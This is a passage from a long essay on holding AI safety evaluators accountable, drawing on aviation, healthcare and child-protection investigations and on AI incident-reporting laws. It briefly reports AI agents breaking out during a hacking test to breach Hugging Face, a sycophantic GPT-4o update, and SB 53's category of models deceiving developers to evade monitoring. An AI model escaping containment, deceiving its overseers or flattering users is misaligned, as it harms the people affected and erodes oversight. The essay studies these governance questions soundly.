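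Robinson's departure matters for safety reporting because the person who edits a safety report sees which doubts reach the final version. But a general judgment of a company's culture doesn't show whether anyone removed a doubt, and people who resign in protest are more critical than those who stay. Resignations also affect later judgments, because if the most worried evaluators leave after an incident, the team's average estimate of the risk will fall even if nobody changes their mind.

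### An employee, a launch and 962 other incidents

In two smaller cases from 2025, companies chose opposite targets for blame. In February, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found hidden instructions for it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without permission. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

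That explanation was a first story, with a culprit, an action and even a defect of character. It left out why one employee could change the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users without anyone checking. In May 2025, three months later, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process. Blaming the first employee had not prevented a similar failure, and the company promised further checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of the instructions only after the second one.

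OpenAI blamed its own decision to launch a GPT-4o update that proved sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. The company released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later said that launching it anyway was "the wrong call".

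The testers come out of this account well, and their colleagues could learn from it that a vague doubt is worth reporting. OpenAI also promised to let such doubts block future launches, even when the metrics look good. But the account suffers from hindsight, because testers may have had similar doubts before many launches that went smoothly, and those doubts don't get publicized. Without a count of them, OpenAI can't tell whether its testers have good instincts or were lucky once. If it now stops every launch that makes a tester uneasy, it may block some that would have gone well. The bigger problem was that none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

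*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news stories. It found that an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Whether and how anyone responded depended heavily on who had built the system, who was harmed and how badly.

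News reports are a poor guide to how often AI fails, because journalists choose what to cover, but they are more useful for showing when blame falls, since much of it arrives through the press. The Hugging Face incident had nearly everything that attracts a response. The developer was famous, and the victim was a company that could investigate the attack itself and whose chief executive had a large audience. An evaluator whose mistake harms scattered people who never learn the cause may face no blame, even if the total harm is greater. If evaluators adjust to this, they will take the most care over the kinds of harm that make news.

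### Why did the companies slow down?

After the incident, OpenAI stopped work on the model most responsible, paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold. In late September it delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. The companies may have learned something new about the danger, become better at judging it or grown more afraid of blame.

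New information is a better explanation here than it was for child protection. An experienced social worker learns little from one more death about how often parents kill their children. But OpenAI described the incident as the first known case of its kind, and the company had underestimated what its models could do. Any sensible evaluator would have raised her estimate of the risk, and her decisions should have changed with it.

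The order of events also suggests that blame was not the whole explanation. On 19 July, staff began to stop the tests because of an internal alert, before anyone had connected OpenAI with the breach at Hugging Face. The broader pause in training came later, when the incident was public, so either the investigation's findings or the press coverage could have prompted it.

Other facts are harder to fit into one explanation. On 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the incident, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Blumenthal, it disclosed at the time that this model was harder to monitor. A company driven by fear of blame would probably not have released a model it said was harder to monitor, though commercial pressure may have been stronger than the fear. Anthropic could read the same public reports and had security incidents of its own, but Jackson and Ford complained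 in August that it had not responded to OpenAI's pause. Anthropic may have felt less pressure because the incident was not its fault, or OpenAI's private records may have contained worse news than its published ones.

Better records would help show whether evaluators became more cautious because of new information or fear of blame. If new information was the cause, they should have raised their risk estimates for models like the ones in the incident and hardly changed them for unrelated dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Fear of blame would probably raise estimates for every danger that might reach the newspapers. It could also change only the decisions, so that a company that used to accept a 10% risk began to block models at 3%. To detect this, a company would need to record each evaluator's probabilities separately from the final decision.

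A team whose judgment had improved would miss fewer dangers without raising more false alarms, whereas a team that was merely frightened would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. Serious incidents are too rare to measure this difference directly, but alerts are more frequent. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule deliberately favours false alarms, and it also protects responders, who can say that they followed it. If the company records how often a pause proves necessary, the rule will produce the figures that were missing in June.

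Delays could also help show whether a company is responding to risk or to press coverage. Before postponing a launch, the company could write down what evidence would end the delay. If it then released the model when that evidence arrived, it was probably responding to the risk. If it instead went ahead without the evidence once coverage had faded, the coverage was more likely the reason for the delay.

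These comparisons need estimates written down before the incident. People who now try to remember how dangerous they thought the models were in June will be influenced by what happened in July. If OpenAI has no dated estimates from that spring, it can't recreate them now and will have to wait for another incident to find out how its evaluators react.

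## Should evaluators be judged by their outcomes or by their reasoning?

If an evaluator approves a model that then does harm, her managers could judge her by the harm (outcome accountability) or by how well she reasoned given what she could have known at the time (process accountability). Process accountability sounds fairer, since nobody controls luck. But a ten-month experiment with 1,850 people found that outcome accountability produced better judgments, contrary to what many psychologists had thought.

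### The early experiments

In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to estimate other people's attitudes. Some participants expected an interview about how they had reached their estimates (process accountability), while others could earn a bonus for accurate ones (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that process accountability led to better-calibrated probabilities. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates thought outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance, like shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

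Later experiments found limits to this advantage. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reported three studies in which process accountability helped with fairly simple judgments, where each clue counts separately, but not with complex ones, where the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Much of an evaluator's work is complex in this way. For example, a model's failure at a dangerous task is reassuring only if the model was trying to succeed. Another paper, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit at all.

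Patil and colleagues also see two flaws in the older experiments. Participants usually did not know what the experimenter considered good reasoning, whereas employees generally know what their managers want to hear. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect, because those participants often expected an interview about their thinking, while many in the outcome groups were only offered money for right answers.

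### Ten months of forecasts

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) ran their experiment within a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Between August 2014 and June 2015, participants estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. They could answer up to 137 questions and update their answers at any time. Everyone first took a 90-minute course in good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

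The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups and judged one on accuracy, one on process and one on both equally. Half of the process score came from activity, such as how often people updated their forecasts and linked to evidence. The other half came from forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the participants' written explanations.

| Judged on | Error of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
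|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The error measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for perfect foresight to 2 for certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125, and someone who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

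The group judged on accuracy did best, and its lead over the process group grew during the season. Individual forecasters differed less than the groups' averages did. A separate group with no accountability did much worse, at 0.41, but its forecasters also received no feedback and were not well matched with the others.

Chang and colleagues think that people learned things from outcomes that were not in the guidelines. The conditions for learning were unusually good, with many questions, clear answers and new accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group learned how each question turned out but did not see its accuracy scores until the season ended, so better feedback may explain part of the gap. Chang and colleagues also accept that a different way of scoring process might have worked better.

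An evaluator who advises on releases has far fewer outcomes to learn from, because she judges few models. The experiment therefore supports outcome accountability for the parts of her work that produce frequent, clear answers, but it provides little evidence about a single decision to release a model.

The last column of the table shows that people judged on process wrote more persuasive explanations, but when readers changed their forecasts, those explanations improved accuracy no more than the other groups' did. Someone reviewing an evaluator's reasoning may likewise reward her for writing well.

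### Nine principles from the police

British police had much the same problem with defensive decisions as child protection did, because officers preferred following rules to using their judgment. The College of Policing consulted psychologists, criminologists, philosophers and officers, then produced a set of principles for judging risky decisions. Munro adapted these principles for child protection after discussing them with several groups of social workers. She did not write the AI versions in the table.

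| Munro's principle | A version for AI evaluators |
|---|---|
| 1. The child's safety and well-being come first | Put the people a model could affect before your own reputation |
| 2. Decisions have to be made under uncertainty | Remember that waiting for another test has costs too |
| 3. Balance harms and benefits | Compare the harm of releasing a model with the harm of withholding it |
| 4. Judge the decision, not the outcome | Judge the advice by the evidence available that day |
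| 5. Take account of the context | Ask how much time, staff and access the evaluator had |
| 6. Expect what comparable peers would have done | Ask what evaluators of similar experience would have advised |
| 7. Learn from successes as well as failures | Review releases that went well |
| 8. Share information | Pass findings to every team that needs them |
| 9. Support staff who follow the principles | Stand by an evaluator who reasoned well, even after an incident |

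Munro offered the principles as a starting point for discussion and did not test whether they improve decisions. She acknowledges that reviewers can apply them carefully and still disagree.

### A release that ends badly

Imagine a company that will not release a model if there is more than a 5% chance that criminals will use it to cause major damage within six months. An evaluator has two weeks to assess a new model. She puts the chance at 4% and notes in her report that she had no time to test the model with a hacking tool that came out that month. The company releases the model. Two months later, criminals combine the model with that tool and shut down a chain of hospitals for three days.

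Under Munro's fourth principle, a reviewer should ask whether the advice was reasonable at the time. If it was, nobody should blame the evaluator for the result. So the reviewer would ask what evidence supported the 4%, how she had checked it, and whether she had told the executive plainly about the missing test. He would also ask why the missing test had not raised her estimate above the 5% limit, since it was already so close.

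The attack is still some evidence against her. Suppose that one evaluator in ten is careless, and that when an evaluator puts a model's chance of causing major damage at 4%, the true chance is 4% if she was careful and 20% if she was careless. The attack then raises the chance that she was careless from 10% to 36%, because such attacks are five times as likely after careless work. That is a good reason to open her file, but she is still more likely to have been careful. Once the reviewer has read the file, he can see how she worked and has less need to infer it from the attack.

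Under the sixth principle, the reviewer considers whether a group of professionals of similar rank, specialism or experience could have made the same decision, even if not all of them agree with it. The reviewer could give five comparable evaluators the file with the outcome removed. If three would have released the model and two would have waited for the missing test, the original evaluator's advice was within the normal range. If all five would have waited, she has more to explain. The five must also apply the standards of the time, because after the attack every evaluator will want to test that tool.

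Comparing AI evaluators with their peers is harder than comparing doctors with theirs, because there are few evaluators and many have worked at the same companies, so they could all share a bad habit. English courts faced a similar problem in medical negligence cases. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* in 1997, judges have been able to reject accepted professional practice if it does not stand up to logical analysis. Someone reviewing an AI evaluator's decisions could apply the same test to accepted practice among evaluators.

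The seventh principle concerns decisions that turned out well, which Munro believes reviewers can learn more from because they are much more common. Suppose the reviewer looks at ten trouble-free releases and finds that seven evaluators had also skipped the newest tools. In that case, skipping them was normal at the company, and dismissing one person would not end the practice. He might also find an evaluator who had asked for an extra week and got it, and could ask how she had persuaded her managers. A review of the hospital attack alone would have missed both facts.

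### Error, recklessness and malice

In a workplace with a just culture, managers punish reckless or malicious conduct but not honest errors. *Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) quotes a Eurocontrol definition under which front-line staff are protected when their actions are in keeping with their training and experience, but not when they commit "gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts".

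Suppose an evaluator's report contains a false test result. If she copied a number from the wrong column, she made an error, and the company should ask why nobody caught it. If she knew that half the tests had crashed and reported them as passed to meet a deadline, she was reckless. If she changed the result to damage the company, she acted maliciously. Some versions of just culture add a category for shortcuts so familiar that people no longer notice the risk, and the usual response to those is coaching.

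Munro does not want a workplace free of blame. She writes that someone who sexually abuses a child in care deserves punishment, but that such cases are rare, and that reviews of child deaths more often describe a series of lapses and misunderstandings. SKYbrary's *Just Culture Manifesto* similarly says that only a very small proportion of human actions are relevant to the criminal law.

An organisation can protect people who make honest errors and still change what work they do. According to Flight Safety Australia, the country's aviation regulator can require someone to retrain, and to stop safety-related work until they have done so, without treating this as punishment. Similarly, an evaluator who lacks a necessary skill should not go on judging models. But a three-month break for retraining may seem to her much like a suspension, and Dekker wants organisations to abolish suspensions after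 incidents because they make people hide mistakes.

### Who draws the line?

Dekker thinks most writing about just culture neglects who decides whether an act was acceptable. Managers often use a checklist that asks, for example, whether someone knowingly broke a procedure. But skilled staff adapt procedures all the time because the written rules don't fit every situation, so somebody still has to decide whether a particular adaptation was acceptable.

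One of his examples is a British heart surgeon who faced manslaughter charges in New Zealand after three patients died. A professional body had found serious deficiencies in the surgeon's work. But the hospital had weak quality controls, and the surgeon testified that only medical students had been available to help with operations. A prosecutor could see a crime in these facts, a medical school poor training, and a hospital manager a staffing problem, and each would propose a different remedy.

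Every institution that could draw the line has a weakness. Courts are independent but may not understand the work, and fear of prosecution can lead people to withhold information. Dekker cites a 50% fall in incident reports after the Netherlands prosecuted air traffic controllers over a near miss. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling their cockpit voice recorders after prosecutors won access to the recording from a fatal crash. A regulator knows the industry better but may want to hide its own part in an accident. A professional body understands the work best but might sacrifice a member to keep outsiders from interfering.

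AI evaluators have no licensing body, so their employer usually decides whether their conduct was acceptable. The employer may also have set the deadline and approved the release. After OpenAI dismissed its three safety staff, outsiders could not judge whether the decision was fair. Dekker recommends involving colleagues who understand the work and having someone other than the person's direct manager handle the case first. He also expects staff to care more about who will judge them than about the exact wording of the rule.

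Dekker goes further and argues that an act is culpable only because someone has labelled it so. The verdict in a hard case does depend on who judges it, but that does not make easy cases doubtful. A fair panel would almost certainly not excuse an evaluator for inventing test results.

### Can fair treatment shelter bad work?

Some people think staff need to fear punishment. In 1996 mechanics loaded oxygen generators without safety caps onto a ValuJet airliner, and the resulting fire killed 110 people. The editor of *Aviation Week* supported prosecuting those responsible and wrote that "there has to be some fear". Dekker replies that the threat of prosecution stops people from reporting errors but not from making them.

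American military hospitals offer a way to test how fear of lawsuits affects care. Active-duty patients treated there cannot sue for negligence, but their families can, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, along with hospital closures on some bases that changed where patients went for care, to estimate the effect of immunity from lawsuits. They found that it reduced inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview with the researchers about the study, attributes much of the reduction to fewer diagnostic tests.

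So the fear of lawsuits seems to have led to extra tests without making patients noticeably healthier. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence suggestive, and a study of this kind could miss a rare harm. The effect was also small, considering how many American doctors admit to defensive medicine. The study shows what happened when military doctors had less reason to fear lawsuits but still had to worry about their superior officers and medical licences. An AI company that promised its evaluators immunity from every consequence would be making a much more radical change. And an unnecessary test of an AI model is far less harmful than a catastrophe, so the same amount of defensive testing might be worthwhile.

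Whether people prefer to judge others by results or by reasoning also depends on whom they trust. Patil and colleagues describe research in which American liberals tended to favour judging corporate personnel managers by results, while conservatives tended to favour this for public school teachers. When participants learned that the people they distrusted had cheated, they wanted even stricter judgment by results. A public that distrusts AI companies will probably want to judge evaluators by results too, whether or not this makes the evaluators more accurate.

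### When good process becomes a ritual

Process accountability can encourage evaluators to follow an accepted procedure that no longer works. Patil and colleagues point out that evaluators can then defend a bad result by saying they did everything "by the book". In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) see signs of this in AI, arguing that developers carry out audits and documentation as "risk-reduction rituals" without checking whether these make anyone safer.

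In aviation, Boeing argued to regulators that a system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on an earlier model's test results to conclude that a new model is safe.

A reviewer can check whether an evaluator reasoned or only followed procedure by asking whether a different test result would have changed her advice. If she would have approved the model whatever the result, the test was a formality. The reviewer can also ask what she left out and why. In the invented case, an evaluator who completed a whole checklist but never mentioned the new hacking tool would have left a tidier file than the one who admitted the gap, but she would have told the executive less about the danger.

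### Who answers for the system?

A reviewer who considers context can end up excusing everyone. Executives might respond to the hospital attack by announcing that "the system failed", promising a new procedure and keeping their bonuses. But one person gave the evaluator only two weeks, and another read about the missing test and released the model anyway. A reviewer can apply Munro's principles to those decisions too. The executive who set the deadline needs a better explanation than the lack of time that the evaluator can plead.

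Blaming the technology can protect leaders in the same way. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm called nH Predict. Families of patients who died allege that the algorithm denied the patients necessary care, and that the company kept using it despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made the decisions. If people blame only the algorithm, nobody has to explain who chose it or why the company kept using it.

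Killoran and Park nevertheless think that investigators should pay attention when the public blames an AI system, because the complaints can reveal what went wrong. They distinguish three kinds. When people complain that they don't understand how a system works, its makers may have explained it badly. When people complain that they could not overrule it, someone may have given it too much authority. And when people call the result unacceptable, the system has broken a rule they expected it to obey.

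After the hospital attack, some critics might think that no company should accept a 4% chance of such damage. They would be objecting to the company's 5% limit, which the evaluator did not choose. Public anger could therefore be a good reason to reconsider the limit but a poor reason to dismiss her. However, Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and they have not tested whether sorting complaints this way helps investigators find causes.

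### Scoring many forecasts together

Evaluators can be judged fairly by outcomes if there are enough outcomes to score. Tetlock and Mellers propose scoring intelligence analysts this way, and an AI company could do the same with evaluators' predictions on small questions, such as whether outside testers will break a safeguard within a month.

In a hypothetical example, two evaluators each answer 100 such questions, and the testers succeed in 20 of them. One evaluator reports her honest estimates. The other sees the same evidence but fears blame for a miss, so she triples the odds before reporting them.

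| Number of questions | Times the testers succeeded | Honest estimate | Frightened estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 10% | 25% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 56% |
| 10 | 7 | 70% | 88% |

The honest evaluator is perfectly calibrated, which nobody would be in practice. The frightened one in effect predicted about 37 successes, nearly twice the true number. The honest evaluator's Brier score is 0.25 and the frightened one's is 0.32. Someone who knew only that testers succeed a fifth of the time and answered 20% to every question would also score 0.32, so by this measure fear has cancelled the whole benefit of the frightened evaluator's expertise.

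But a manager who looked at only one question could easily reach the opposite conclusion. The honest evaluator gave a 10% chance of success to the attacks in 70 questions, and seven succeeded, exactly the rate she predicted. If one of those seven had made the news, she would have looked complacent and her frightened colleague wiser.

A company must also avoid penalising useful warnings. If an evaluator estimates that testers have a 70% chance of breaking a safeguard, and the engineers strengthen it in response, the attack may fail because they acted on her warning. The company should score her forecast only against the version she assessed. It also needs someone else to choose the questions, since she could otherwise improve her score by picking easy ones.

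### Why catastrophes are hard to score

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare catastrophes, the dangers that worry people most. Suppose an evaluator gives each new model one chance in a thousand of causing a catastrophe, but the true figure is one in a hundred. Over 20 releases, there is an 82% chance that nothing happens. If she were right, the chance would be 98%, so 20 releases without a catastrophe hardly distinguish a good estimate from one that is ten times too low. The company would need about 300 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe, and it could not wait for that evidence before correcting her.

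A good record on small questions is only indirect evidence of good judgment on large ones. An evaluator may be excellent at predicting whether testers will break a safeguard but have no special insight into whether a model could help start a pandemic. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback.

For a rare catastrophe, a reviewer has to rely mainly on the evaluator's reasoning. The reviewer can make this judgment less subjective by asking the evaluator to break the danger into steps, some of which she can test. For example, a pandemic might require that a model give correct laboratory instructions, that a novice be able to follow them, and that nobody notice in time. The company can score her forecasts of whether novices will complete harmless versions of the laboratory work, but not her forecast of the pandemic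 itself.

The tournament offers some support for combining the two kinds of accountability. People judged on both were more persuasive than those judged on accuracy alone, and nearly as accurate. But Patil and colleagues warn that people with two goals often pursue one and neglect the other. If a company ties an evaluator's bonus to her forecasting score and files the reviews of her reasoning without acting on them, she will soon learn that the score matters more.

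## How can AI incidents be investigated without distorting later judgments?

After a serious incident, the people who know most about what went wrong often have the most to lose by explaining it. Suppose an evaluator had a doubt about a model and left it out of her report. If she tells an investigator why, the company can fix whatever discouraged her. But her managers could fire her for leaving it out, and someone suing the company could quote her in court.

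Aviation separates safety investigations from inquiries into fault. Safety investigators find out what happened and recommend changes, but they cannot punish anyone. Police, regulators, employers and people claiming damages can still seek to assign fault, but they have to gather most of their evidence themselves. Child protection in England has often mixed the two. In the Baby P case, the minister removed Haringey's director within hours of receiving an inspection report, so staff elsewhere had a reason to be careful with the next inspector.

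### After a plane crash

Annex 13 sets out the international rules for investigating air accidents, and ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) explains how countries should apply them. Investigators work only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. They should have immediate access to all relevant evidence without first needing a court's consent. They also investigate serious incidents, in which an accident very nearly happened, so an inquiry can begin even if nobody has died. ICAO notes that accidents and serious incidents differ "only in the result".

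Countries must normally keep certain investigation records out of courtrooms and newspapers, including the statements investigators take from witnesses, the investigators' analysis and opinions, and drafts of their report. ICAO reasons that witnesses who expect their words to be used against them will stop talking, which will hamper the next investigation.

Much of the other evidence stays available. Investigators try to keep copies and leave the originals with whoever made them, so a prosecutor can get an airline's maintenance log from the airline, but may not be able to get what the mechanic told investigators about it. Cockpit voice recordings have stronger protection, no matter who holds them, because they exist mainly for investigators and because pilots might speak less freely while flying if they feared others would listen.

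Even protected records can reach a court. Each country names an authority, often a court, to decide whether the reason for disclosing a record outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and later ones. ICAO calls this a balancing test. An investigator therefore can't honestly promise a witness that nobody else will see her statement.

Under a firmer rule in the U.S. Code, nobody suing for damages may use any part of an accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates crashes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines such a report as the one containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. That seems to leave its investigators' factual findings available, and one side argued roughly this in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*. But the court struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration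 that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The rule covers only civil claims, so it doesn't protect anyone from a criminal charge. English courts are more permissive. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2013), a judge allowed a dead passenger's family to use an official crash report in their claim against the pilot.

### Reporting to an agency that cannot punish

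Most mistakes in aviation never lead to an investigation. To learn about them, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, arranged in 1975 for NASA to collect confidential reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the terms. NASA removes all names before passing on what it has learned, and returns the identifying strip of the form to the reporter as a receipt. If the FAA learns of her mistake from another source, it can still record a violation. But it will not fine or suspend her if she reported the mistake within ten days, broke the rule by accident and had no other violation in the previous five years.

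Pilots who report their mistakes to NASA get only limited immunity. NASA sends reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, and a pilot whose mistake shows she isn't competent to fly gets no waiver. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studied nine American industries and called NASA's system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. The paper found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer reports that could lead to a fine.

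An AI evaluator would gain less from a regulator's offer of immunity than a pilot does. The FAA can offer a pilot immunity because it controls the licence she is afraid of losing. An evaluator has no licence and is more likely to fear her employer, the press and the courts. A regulator's promise does not bind any of them, so legislators would have to protect her in some other way.

### A safe space in English hospitals

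England has written a protection of this kind into law for healthcare. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates risks to patients, and the *Health and Care Act 2022* forbids it to disclose the material it holds for its investigations, such as what a nurse said in an interview. An investigator who knowingly or recklessly discloses such material, and at least suspects that doing so is unlawful, commits an offence.

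HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists the exceptions. Investigators may disclose material to deal with a serious and continuing safety risk, and in some circumstances in connection with an investigation or prosecution. Anyone can also apply to the High Court under the *Health and Care Act 2022* for an order to release it. Patients and prosecutors can still request the hospital's own records in the usual way.

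Some patients still feel shut out. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a lawyer describes a client who asked the body's predecessor for documents shortly before the Act passed. The client had an arguable right to see them then, but the lawyer thought the new law had removed that right and complained that the law "casts a cloak of secrecy" over the investigators' work.

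The protection also depends on whether staff believe in it. The government planned to give HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects and regulates hospitals, and promised to keep the legal protections. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that patient-safety managers doubted staff would speak as openly to a regulator. Ministers dropped the plan in October 2026, and HSSIB now keeps its status, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet. The managers may well have been right, but nobody had tested their prediction.

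Protected investigations do not prevent prosecutions. Seven people died when a tram overturned in Croydon, south London, in 2016. Rail safety investigators examined the crash under similar rules, and in 2022 the rail regulator charged the driver, Transport for London and the company that ran the trams. UK Inquest Law Blog's *Accessing protected AIB material in a criminal trial* reports that the two organisations pleaded guilty and paid £14 million in fines. A jury acquitted the driver.

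In the tram case, a psychologist who prepared a report for the prosecution had earlier helped the safety investigators and seen their protected material. This problem would arise more often with AI, because few people understand the most advanced models and the same handful might advise both safety investigators and prosecutors.

### Child protection tries to stop blaming

Child protection agencies have long tried to separate learning from blame. In 1988 the government introduced serious case reviews so that local agencies could examine children's deaths and serious injuries. Guidance in 1999 asked reviewers to make the process a lesson rather than an ordeal, and guidance in 2013 added that professionals should be able to take part without fear of blame for what they had done in good faith.

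In *Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019*, Dickens, Taylor and colleagues (2022) found that fear of blame persisted despite the guidance. In 2016, an official review by Alan Wood called serious case reviews a "discredited model" and noted that people still saw them as a way of deciding who was responsible. When Dickens and colleagues held discussions with professionals in 2022, some worried that reviews could "grind practitioners into the ground", though others said taking part had helped them.

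Publicity may also have made agencies reluctant to hold reviews. From summer 2010, they had to publish the full report unless they had a strong reason not to. The number of reviews fell from 280 in 2007–09 to 178 in 2009–11, with a sharp drop in the second year. Reviews of deaths caused directly by maltreatment stayed at about 28 a year, so the change came mostly in cases where agencies had more discretion. The Baby P case might have raised the earlier figure and made the fall look steeper. But a national panel, whose members included the head of the air accident investigators, later suspected that some agencies proposed other kinds of inquiry to avoid having to publish.

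In 2018–19 the government replaced serious case reviews with a new system. Local agencies now carry out a rapid review first, then a longer local practice review if they expect to learn more from it. The national Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel oversees these reviews and reviews some cases itself.

Nobody seems to have measured whether blame fell after the reform. By the end of 2021, agencies had started 372 of the new local reviews and completed 117. Dickens and colleagues saw signs that the new approach was taking hold, but they had no figures on staff's fear of blame before and after the change. Reports became much shorter, and the average number of recommendations fell from 47 in 2009–11 to 10 in 2017–19, but this was under the old system. The reform also left out the legal protection for people who speak to investigators, which aviation relies on most. A social worker who speaks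 to a reviewer has no protection like that of a nurse who speaks to HSSIB.

Mills, a retired child protection social worker, thinks the whole approach is wrong. In *Focus on what went wrong isn’t making child protection safer*, he argued in May 2026 that there is no evidence that reviews have made any child safer. He wants agencies to study ordinary work, most of which achieves some success, and opposes a government plan for a new authority to take over and expand the panel's role. Dickens and colleagues agree that improvements are hard to trace to reviews, but point out that a review also holds agencies to account and can be a kind of memorial to the child. Even if staff could learn more from ordinary cases than from deaths, the public would still expect someone to explain each death.

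### What the law asks of AI companies

In November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since passed its own law. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the Californian, New York and European definitions differ on whether an event has to cause harm to count as an incident.

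| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most powerful models | Large developers of such models | Makers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A state office | National authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Usually 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
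| Near misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | As in California | No separate duty to report them |

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it. The fourth is closer to a near miss, and requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

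Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt, and the agents broke out during a test, though the test was of hacking, not deception. The company's lawyers could have argued about whether the agents had deceived anyone and how much the danger had grown. The definition also gives legal weight to an evaluator's wording. If she writes that a model's behaviour "materially" increased the risk, her company may have 15 days to tell the state. A company could choose a milder word to avoid reporting, much as English hospital staff reclassified pressure ulcers as something that did not count.

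SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, including those from journalists. But it contains no promise like NASA's that the authorities will not use a report against whoever sent it. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a breach of the law. The company would pay any penalty, but an evaluator's notes could become evidence in the case.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of harm, at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but the final one uses California's definition. The governor's office announced the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents when the governor signed the law in December 2025. Like California, New York offers companies no immunity in return for reporting.

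The EU has two sets of rules for reporting AI incidents. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has already happened. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can fine them for breaking the rules. A voluntary Code of Practice gives signatories more detailed instructions, including a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model. Under the code, companies should mention near misses that seem connected with a serious incident but don't have to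 report a near miss on its own.

All these laws are mainly about accountability. Through them, governments learn about harm and gain grounds to act, but collect little of the kind of information that NASA gets from pilots. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for reporting near misses in AI. Such a system would need people willing to speak up, because automatic monitors miss a lot. In one study of cloud AI services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38% of the incidents.

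### What whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which comes close to describing an evaluator's job. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about what they have reasonable grounds to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

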